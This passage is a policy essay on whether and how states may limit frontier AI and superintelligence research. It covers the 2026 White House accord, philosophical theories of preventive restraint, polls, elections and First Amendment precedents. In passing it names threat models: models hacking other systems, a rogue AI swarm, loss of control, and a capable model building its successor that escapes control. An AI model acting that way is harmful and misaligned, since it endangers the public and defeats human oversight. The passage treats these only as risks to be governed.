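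On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in detail. The company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and ensure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and sees that the company fixes any problems.

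The accord covers training, so it regulates more of what happens inside the laboratory than most AI laws do. But it does not limit a model's capability or require a waiting period.

The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed is unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, and the companies will work out standards at their own regular meetings. If one of them hired a lenient auditor, nobody could sue it for breaking the accord. Customers or investors might still sue a company that lied about its safeguards, but the case would concern the lie rather than the research. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* notes that the text leaves room to make some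 of the commitments legally binding later.

Trump defended the arrangement, telling reporters he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. He also thinks AI drives the American stock market, so he has reason to avoid rules that might slow it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that companies already have strong incentives to make AI safe. As evidence, he says Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

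A company has an incentive to protect its customers and its reputation. OpenAI had that incentive and still failed to use precautions that would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Pressure from investors works against that incentive. By mid-September, the major AI companies had issued about $320 billion in bonds that year, according to an estimate cited by Business Standard. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, companies will also find it harder to police themselves.

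### Limits that opponents of a ban accept

Zuckerberg comes closest to rejecting any binding limit on frontier AI, though he signed the accord. Trump resists limits on research but wants some rules on use. The Persuasion essay supports more regulation than either of them, calling for the government to develop the expertise to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. It opposes a ban on superintelligence but would apparently accept something close to a licensing system. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences to build AI but accept audits, and they regard chip export controls and voluntary testing before release as fairly modest measures.

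Opponents of legal restraint prefer liability, which would let a company research whatever it liked but make it pay for any damage. No official would have to predict which experiment was dangerous. But a company would pay only for harm that occurs. The Hugging Face attack was a serious warning, yet full compensation for it would have cost OpenAI very little. Courts may also struggle to establish which developer caused a loss.

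For liability to replace limits on research, the worst accidents must also leave a company that can pay and people it can compensate. Anthropic, which was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion when it prepared to sell shares, might be able to cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a rogue swarm. A small developer could not, unless the law required it to carry insurance. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue.

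## What would give a state the right to forbid this research

Liability cannot remedy extinction, so the alternative is to forbid dangerous research in advance. Philosophers have long argued about when a state may restrict people who have not yet hurt anyone. Their theories would allow some limits on frontier research but differ on how much proof the state needs and who has to agree.

### Harm, risk and compensation

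In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle rules out forbidding something for a person's own good, or because the majority finds it distasteful. Mill thought a "definite risk of damage" to other people was enough to bring an act within the reach of the law, even before anybody got hurt.

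The word "definite" is hard to apply to AI, because nobody understands the risks of superintelligence as well as engineers understand how often chemical tanks leak and what the chemicals do. Mill also thought that a risk to others was not enough to justify interference. The state must also ask whether interfering would do more good than harm, and he warned that governments abuse preventive powers more easily than the power to punish. Because poisons have innocent uses as well as murderous ones, he wanted shops to label them and record who bought them, and would have supported a ban only if people used them for nothing but murder. Existing AI models also have many innocent uses, so his reasoning favours registration and inspection for them. A ban on superintelligence fits his argument if Yudkowsky is right that nobody could use one safely.

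The harm principle also excludes a popular reason for forbidding research, the prospect of AI taking jobs, which the data centre bill of March 2026 cites. Mill held that people who lose out in fair competition have no right to stop the winners. The prospect of job losses might still justify helping the workers.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian, discussed risk in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If the state forbade every act that might hurt someone, nobody could drive a car. But if it allowed any act as long as the actor paid for the harm, people would live in fear of what others might do to them, and no one can compensate the dead. Nozick concluded that a state may forbid some risky acts but must compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage in ordinary life. In his example, other people may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, even though he might never have had an accident,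 but they owe him something towards the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to a man who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, because that isn't part of a normal life.

Frontier research is closer to the roulette player's case, because few people do it and most of them could earn a good living from other technical work. A state that took away everyone's ordinary computers would owe much more compensation. Owners of chips that were legal when they bought them fall in between, and would have less to claim under MIRI's draft treaty, which lets them keep the chips. Nozick's rule compensates the researcher who has to stop but not the patient whose treatment the ban delays, even though the patient may lose far more.

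### Authority, shared reasons and votes

Joseph Raz gave a different account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that people normally have reason to obey an authority if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Researchers already have a strong reason to avoid killing everyone, but many of them believe that if they stopped, a competitor would carry on. A law that stopped all of them at once would let each act on that reason, and the officials enforcing it would not need to understand AI better than the researchers do. The July staff letter suggests that some researchers see their position this way.

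A company's staff may know more than any official about whether a particular training method is dangerous. An agency that was guessing would not help anyone act on their reasons. Raz thought a government could have authority over some people and subjects but not others, so his account supports a uniform compute limit or waiting period more readily than a list of approved methods, at least until the agency employs people who can judge those methods. On his account, outside evaluators' access to the laboratories also matters morally, because a government that cannot see the research has a weaker claim to direct it.

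Raz's test depends on the reasons people actually have, whatever they believe. If frontier research is deadly, a researcher who is sure it is harmless should still obey a ban on it. The test doesn't help a legislature that has to act while the facts are in dispute.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people in a free society will always differ about religion and the purpose of life, so when they use state power on fundamental matters, they owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept. A bishop who believes that building a superior mind usurps God's role would need to offer an atheist a different reason for a ban. Survival is an obvious candidate. But Rawls also wanted citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings, and the claim that AI will kill everyone is very controversial.

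Informed people disagree about whether frontier AI research will lead to disaster. Both sides can accept that this disagreement exists and that the possible loss is enormous. A legislator could offer these points as a reason for caution to someone who doubts the danger, but they would not establish how much caution the state may impose.

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), would settle such disagreements by democratic decision. He argues that giving each citizen an equal say publicly treats them as equals, so the losers have a duty, within limits, to accept the result. If Congress passed a ban after open debate, American researchers who thought it foolish would have this duty, but people in North Korea would not, because they had no vote. MIRI's draft would allow force against projects in countries that never joined, so its defenders need to appeal to self-defence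 as well as to democracy. People in other countries also have no say when Congress does nothing about the risk that American companies create for them.

### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom makes a general case for preventive powers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. For example, suppose physicists had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, cities would not last long.

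Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Extremely effective policing and global governance could protect such a world. He sketches an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that continuously records what they do. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and acknowledges that such powers could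 lead to tyranny.

Émile Torres fears in "Against Longtermism" (2021) that this kind of reasoning could make total surveillance look sensible. The economist Robin Hanson warned in "World Government Risks Collective Suicide" (2018) that if one government ruled everywhere, a single disastrous decision could ruin the whole world, with no independent country left to recover.

The urn is also an imperfect metaphor, because a ball's colour can change. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, shares much of Bostrom's worry and expects that people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. But he points out that an invention's danger depends on its surroundings and on earlier inventions. A virus that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune. This supports building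 defences first. For a recipe that no defence could stop, Nielsen thinks the only protection would probably be to suppress the branch of science that leads to it.

Bostrom's argument supports narrower powers over AI than monitoring everyone with recording devices. The state would have to monitor everyone if anyone could cause a catastrophe at home, but as long as frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, it can monitor those instead.

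### Whose estimate of the danger counts

Under any of these theories, someone has to judge how large the risk is, and the public is divided. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

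Nielsen gives three reasons why better evidence may not end the disagreement. If people can already describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't take a superhuman mind. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who knows a convincing route has good reason not to publish it.

Suppose that out of 100 citizens, 55 put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 25 put it at 5% and 20 put it at 25%. They are considering a thirty-year ban that would remove the danger completely. By the earlier calculation of lives lost to delay, the ban would be expected to save as many lives as it loses at a risk of 2.2% if AI would otherwise prevent a tenth of all deaths, and at 22% if it would prevent all of them.

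| Whose estimate counts | Chance of catastrophe | Verdict if AI would prevent 10% of deaths | Verdict if AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 55 least worried | 0.1% | No ban | No ban |
| The 25 in the middle | 5% | Ban | No ban |
| The 20 most worried | 25% | Ban | Ban |
| Majority vote | 0.1% (the median) | No ban | No ban |
| Ordinary average | 6.3% | Ban | No ban |
| Geometric average of the odds | 0.9% | No ban | No ban |

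The ordinary average is

0.55 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% ≈ 6.3%.

Five of those 6.3 points come from the 20 most worried citizens. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to extremely high estimates and here brings the figure below 1%. So a government could reach opposite verdicts from the same opinions by changing how it averages them. The majority is also fragile, since a narrow majority would favour the ban in the first case if six of the least worried citizens came to accept the 5% estimate.

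Independent experts are better placed than voters to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but they have no special right to decide how much risk everyone should accept. It would be sensible for experts to publish their estimates, including their disagreements, and for elected lawmakers to decide how much risk is acceptable. This arrangement is imperfect because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

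### Whether a company needs consent

A company might have to justify going ahead with the research, just as the state has to justify stopping it. Even at the least worried citizens' estimate, a 0.1% chance that the research kills everyone, the expected number of deaths in a population of 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. At 5% it is 415 million, and at 25% about 2.1 billion.

People impose risks on one another all the time without asking. If every driver needed the consent of every pedestrian, nobody could drive. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger other people, but most of those people also travel by road or eat food that came by road. Frontier AI currently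 fits this description badly, because a few companies create the risk for everyone, while a farmer in Malawi may get little in return. It would fit better if the medical advances that AI's supporters expect reached poor countries too.

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient, which suggests that everyone stands to gain. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the patient may refuse even a good operation. Customers who pay for a chatbot have agreed to use it, but it would be a stretch to say they have also agreed to the training of a superintelligence, let alone on behalf of their neighbours.

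Unanimous consent is impossible, because one person could block the research and another could block the ban. The practical substitute is a decision by governments that answer to the people at risk. This leaves open whether those governments should allow the research, but it counts against letting companies decide alone.

The companies' position is weaker if their own staff believe the danger is high. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, considers the risk from present models low but puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Someone who believes that cannot defend going ahead by calling the danger unproven. The usual defence is that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. On Raz's account, that is a good reason to want a law that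 binds all developers.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists reach a broad consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The number of signatories later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

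The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement looks more like a long pause, because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition. But it leaves open who would decide that the conditions had been met, how broad a consensus has to be and which country's public has to agree.

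The two conditions resemble Rawls's demand for uncontroversial science and Christiano's for a democratic decision, but they shift the burden of proof. Rawls placed it on the people using state power, whereas the Statement's supporters would keep the prohibition until its opponents had made their case. A scientific dispute that might have prevented a ban under Rawls's standard would therefore keep this one in place. This is reasonable if lifting the ban by mistake could kill everyone, though it gives a sizeable minority of worried scientists something close to a veto.

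The second condition is harder to defend alone. Suppose scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe and the public still refused to accept it. Mill would say that dislike does not justify a ban. Supporters could answer that even a controllable superintelligence might give its owner far too much power, which is a harm in Mill's sense. But then the harm would justify the ban, and the public's refusal alone still would not.

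### What the polls measure

Polls give some evidence about public consent, but support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The Future of Life Institute commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that appeared alongside the Statement. Its description of superhuman AI mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made respondents choose between pairs of policies. In a survey reported by Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress asked respondents whether they supported the Sanders-Casar bill.

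| Poll and date | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should develop | 30% never; a further 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on stronger AI, or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Temporary ban on stronger AI, or mandatory safety standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% |
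| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

Support for a ban among the same voters was 63% or 21%, depending on the other options offered. The 68% who supported the Sanders-Casar bill probably include many people who would have chosen mandatory standards if the pollster had offered them. But the AI Policy Institute also found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. A ban limited to superintelligence may therefore be more popular than a ban on any system stronger than today's.

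The institute behind the Statement has overstated the results of its survey. Hardin quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". According to the press release, only 5% supported unregulated development. But the full results show that 16% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and another 16% had mixed or uncertain views.

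Polls from September 2026 point to support for slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States could slow down and still do that only if China slowed down too.

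The surveys are good evidence that most Americans would accept binding safety rules. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular ban, because answering a pollster has no consequences for the respondent and few will have thought about twenty-year prison sentences or laboratory inspections. The surveys also do not measure the consent of people outside the United States.

### What voters decided in November 2026

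The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Trish (2026) reports in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but she warns that exit polls need careful interpretation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the same poll as covering AI and data centres together, which would make it harder to tell which of them mattered to voters. They say voters appear to have given Congress a mandate to deal with AI, but that it is unclear what form that will take.

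Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of the votes. The average margin was 49 percentage points, by Trish's count. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where construction had already begun.

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes votes by individual communities rather than whole states, despite its headline. It counts at least six that banned construction and stopped planned projects. Many of the other measures were much milder. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that some applied only to sites above a power threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water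 a day.

People also often mentioned water and electricity to pollsters. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 28% mentioned the environment when they explained their views, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Gallup found that half of opponents mentioned resource use. A company could satisfy many of these people by making its building quieter and generating its own power, even if it used the building to train a more dangerous model.

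The votes are still some evidence of what people think about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in its exit poll, people who thought AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about a data centre whose AI systems would have to meet safety and other rules, support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38%. Some of the opposition therefore seems to be about the lack of regulation. But the rules included retraining for workers, so the fall can't be attributed to fear of frontier research alone.

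A research ban would also require a broader power than the voters claimed. A town that refuses a data centre controls the use of its own land, and the company can build somewhere else. A ban would forbid people to do the research anywhere in the country.

### When the state breaks its own rules

An election does not make everything a government later does legitimate. One objection to Yudkowsky's argument for predictable and avoidable force is that he links such force too closely to the state. On this view, legitimacy comes from following norms, and holding office is not enough. A state can be lawless, and its opponents can be more faithful to the law than it is, as in the English Civil War. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640 and collected a tax called ship money without its consent. In January 1642 he entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five members. When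 Parliament fought him later that year, its supporters claimed to be defending the rules he had broken.

The objection is right that a state's orders are not legitimate just because a state gives them. Yudkowsky largely concedes this, since he describes how a well-run state behaves and says that not every country has one. But the example of Parliament does not show that anyone with good principles may take over the state's role, because Parliament was an established institution that passed public ordinances and raised taxes to pay an army. Its example also shows that a group faithful to norms at the start of a conflict may not be faithful to them by the end. In December 1648 soldiers kept out the members who wanted to negotiate with the king, and the remaining members set up a court to try him although the House of Lords had refused to agree.

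The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller offers a more useful way to apply the idea. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he argued that a government owes its citizens rules that are general, public, clear and possible to obey, and that its officials must follow them. A government that prosecuted only its critics' companies under an AI ban would fail this test even if Congress had passed the ban by a large majority. The Trump administration has given some grounds for concern by keeping its rulebook for frontier models private, and critics called its June 2026 order against Anthropic unstructured. On Raz's account, a government that failed in these ways could still have the right to enforce a clear compute limit without having the right to decide in secret which models are acceptable.

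### A checklist for a legitimate limit

The theories differ on when a limit is justified, but they are fairly similar on how a state should impose one. Of their requirements, an end date is the hardest to reconcile with the case for a ban, because the danger might continue after the ban expires. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by setting a long term and voting on renewal well before it ends. The renewal vote would also give a say to people who were too young to vote when the law was passed.

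| Test | What the law should do | A proposal that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Let researchers find out before they start what is forbidden | The Sanders-Casar bill makes guilt depend partly on what a finished model can do |
| Generality | Treat everyone whose work poses the same danger alike | MIRI's draft gives the United States and China vetoes that other countries lack |
| Proportion | Use the mildest measure that would reduce the danger enough | Dissolving a company under the Sanders-Casar bill would punish innocent staff and customers |
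| Review | Let an independent body hear appeals and correct mistakes | Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself |
| End date | Expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it | The Sanders-Casar prohibition of superintelligence is permanent |
| The state's own laboratories | Bind military and intelligence agencies, and let outsiders inspect them | The White House accord covers six companies and no government laboratory |

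## Whether a state may forbid research: rights and precedents

A government with good moral grounds for limiting research still needs the legal power to do it. In the United States the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Publishing a paper is plainly speech, while training a model on ten thousand chips looks more like running a factory. Much AI research falls between the two because researchers write their methods as computer code, which both explains a method to other people and makes a machine carry it out.

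### Computer code as speech

American judges dealt with this problem in the 1990s, when the government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish it, and he sued.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected Bernstein's source code, because cryptographers express ideas in code much as mathematicians do in equations. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, which other software translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The government argued that code was different from other expression because it could control a computer. The judges answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and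 that this should not give officials the power to censor speech.

The export licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning that they stopped speech before anyone could hear it. Courts distrust such rules, but may accept a licensing scheme with strict safeguards. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), officials must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must be able to get a quick court ruling, and in at least some cases the government must go to court and prove its case. The export rules gave officials 90 days to decide, but allowed them to refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

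Bernstein's victory did not last. A majority of the court's judges voted to rehear the case, and the order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its rules, and in 2003 a district judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new ones, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

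A similar case produced a narrower ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard. Its decision binds federal trial judges in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but not in California, where most frontier companies are based.

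### Research that is secret from birth

Nuclear weapons led to much stricter rules on knowledge, though scientists began the secrecy themselves. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others in the United States held back papers on nuclear fission. One showed that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, ruled it out and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. *Security Classification of Information*, a history by Arvin Quist, describes the decision to withhold the papers as extraordinary for academic scientists. An earlier attempt at secrecy failed in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway.

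After the war Congress turned the habit into law. The Atomic Energy Act covers "Restricted Data", which means all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and on using that material to generate energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. A person who worked out a bomb design at home, without ever seeing a government secret, would have created classified information.

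A milder law, passed in 1951, lets the government order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret, and the inventor can claim compensation. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists both laws among the federal controls on science that private people produce. Neither would be easy to copy for AI. A company can avoid the patent law by never applying for a patent, and a rule that made all research on better training methods secret as soon as it was produced would cover thousands of people who have never worked for the government.

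### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

A court has tested the born-secret rule against the First Amendment only once. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how hydrogen bombs work and asked it to check the technical details. Howard Morland, the freelancer who wrote the article, said he had used only unclassified sources. He and his editor thought government secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear weapons properly. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

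On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin forbade the magazine to publish the secret parts of its article while the case continued. He wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but that it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful ban, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war, which nobody could undo.

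This is very close to the argument for caution about superintelligence, and supporters of restraint can fairly cite it. Warren had a stronger case than they do, though, because five countries already had hydrogen bombs, Congress had passed a law on this kind of information, and the physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article revealed the essential design. Even so, Warren stretched the law. The usual standard comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Stewart would have allowed a prior restraint only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It is hard to see how an article that might save another government some years of work could do immediate damage.

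No higher court ruled on his reasoning. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, pointing out published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Another newspaper then printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, described the secret. The government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October, according to the court's entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* published the article in November.

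The injunction had lasted about six months. Warren's decision shows that an American judge may suppress a description of a dangerous technology, but it binds no other court. The order also failed, because other people could work out the same facts. Any secrecy rule for AI methods would have the same serious weakness, because researchers in different companies often discover those methods independently.

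### Training runs, experiments and algorithms

A ban on large training runs has the best chance of surviving in court. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. It held that the government may restrict conduct that also carries a message if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts expression no more than necessary. A limit of 10^25 operations applies regardless of the content of a model's output, and preventing AI agents from breaking into other people's computers is clearly an important interest.

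In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and nobody can read, though it probably does protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect, but the court expressly left that question open. The comparison may still persuade a judge, although the First Amendment protects recorded songs, which are also stored as long strings of numbers that no one can read.

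A more ambitious argument against regulation is that developers express themselves when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. Barthold (2026) makes this argument in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choice of posts to show as editorial judgement. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, applies a related idea to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written set of principles. Özden argues that to meet the Pentagon's demands, the company would have had to make new models willing to take part in mass surveillance and help with autonomous weapons. In his view, the government could not compel this, just as the Supreme Court held in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) that it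 could not compel a web designer to create a site expressing a view she rejects.

These are good arguments against a law that tells companies what values to give their models, but weaker ones against a compute limit, which leaves that choice to them. Companies could still compare the limit to a Minnesota tax on large amounts of paper and ink, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1983 because it singled out the press. A court that saw frontier models mainly as a way of publishing ideas might be similarly suspicious of a special limit on computing power. The limit would be more likely to survive a challenge if Congress based it on evidence about hacking and loss of control, and left out complaints about what chatbots say.

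If judges treated training as speech, the details of each proposal would matter more. Mark and Scher think licensing would then be easier to defend than a moratorium, because a licensing law can include clear standards and a right to go to court. The Sanders-Casar pause has no fixed length, so it would probably fail the *Freedman* requirement of a short, definite delay. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days looks better, but he would let an agency extend it. Without a maximum extension and court review, it would have much the same defect as the export rules in Bernstein's case. Vague definitions would make that defect worse by giving officials more discretion.

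Safety tests that examine a model's answers also raise a free speech problem. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of speech, so a court might require it to be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think such a rule could meet that standard. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without proof that an attack was near. But that case involved foreign groups the government had already named as terrorists, and the Court said it was not deciding whether Congress could extend the ban to domestic organizations. The case is therefore weaker support for restricting American researchers.

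It is harder to predict how courts would treat a ban on experiments. The Supreme Court has called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment", but it did so in a case about loyalty oaths for teachers, and it has never recognized a general right to carry out experiments. Governments already restrict experiments on people, animals and dangerous germs because the work itself can hurt someone. Testing a new training method on a small model usually endangers nobody directly, though people may later use the result in dangerous ways. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid such work largely to stop people from learning better methods, and a government would struggle to argue that this aim is unrelated to expression. The government would have a stronger case for restricting experiments in which a very capable model helps to build its successor, because the experiment itself could get out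 of control.

A ban on publishing an algorithm would probably fail in court, because it would be a prior restraint on scientific speech and no one could show that a particular paper would surely cause immediate disaster. In September 2025, Mark and Scher could find no demonstration of destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided evidence of harm, but it would not show that any one method leads to catastrophe. The government has more room to restrict a working program. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the software did. A law might therefore stop a researcher from releasing ready-to-run training code but leave her free to explain the same method in a journal, even though a skilled reader may be able to recreate the code from the explanation.

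None of these predictions is certain. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software is speech, and much of the writing on AI comes from people with a stake in the answer. Scher, for example, also helped write MIRI's draft treaty. On its page for a later version of his paper with Mark, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, MIRI calls the analysis a starting point because the subject lies outside the team's expertise. Even the mildest instrument, requiring AI companies to disclose information, carries some legal risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws of this kind may violate the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak.

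### Freedom of research in Europe

Some constitutions explicitly protect research. Germany's Basic Law says that research shall be free, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar clause. Even so, in 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including rules that affected researchers. It reasoned that lawmakers had a special duty of care because scientists had not settled the long-term effects. A government could use the same reasoning to defend an AI law. But the German rules let research continue under conditions, so the judgment offers less support for a permanent ban.

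### Four limits on biological research

Biology provides the best evidence of what happens when people agree, or a government orders them, to stop a line of research.

| Limit | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | Scientists, through a public letter | July 1974 to February 1975 | No known breach |
| Higher-risk DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts | The city council | July 1976 to February 1977 | Harvard and MIT complied |
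| Human reproductive cloning | National and state lawmakers | Permanent in Britain and many other countries | No confirmed birth |
| Funding for some gain-of-function research | The White House | October 2014 to December 2017 | Held for federal grants, with exceptions |

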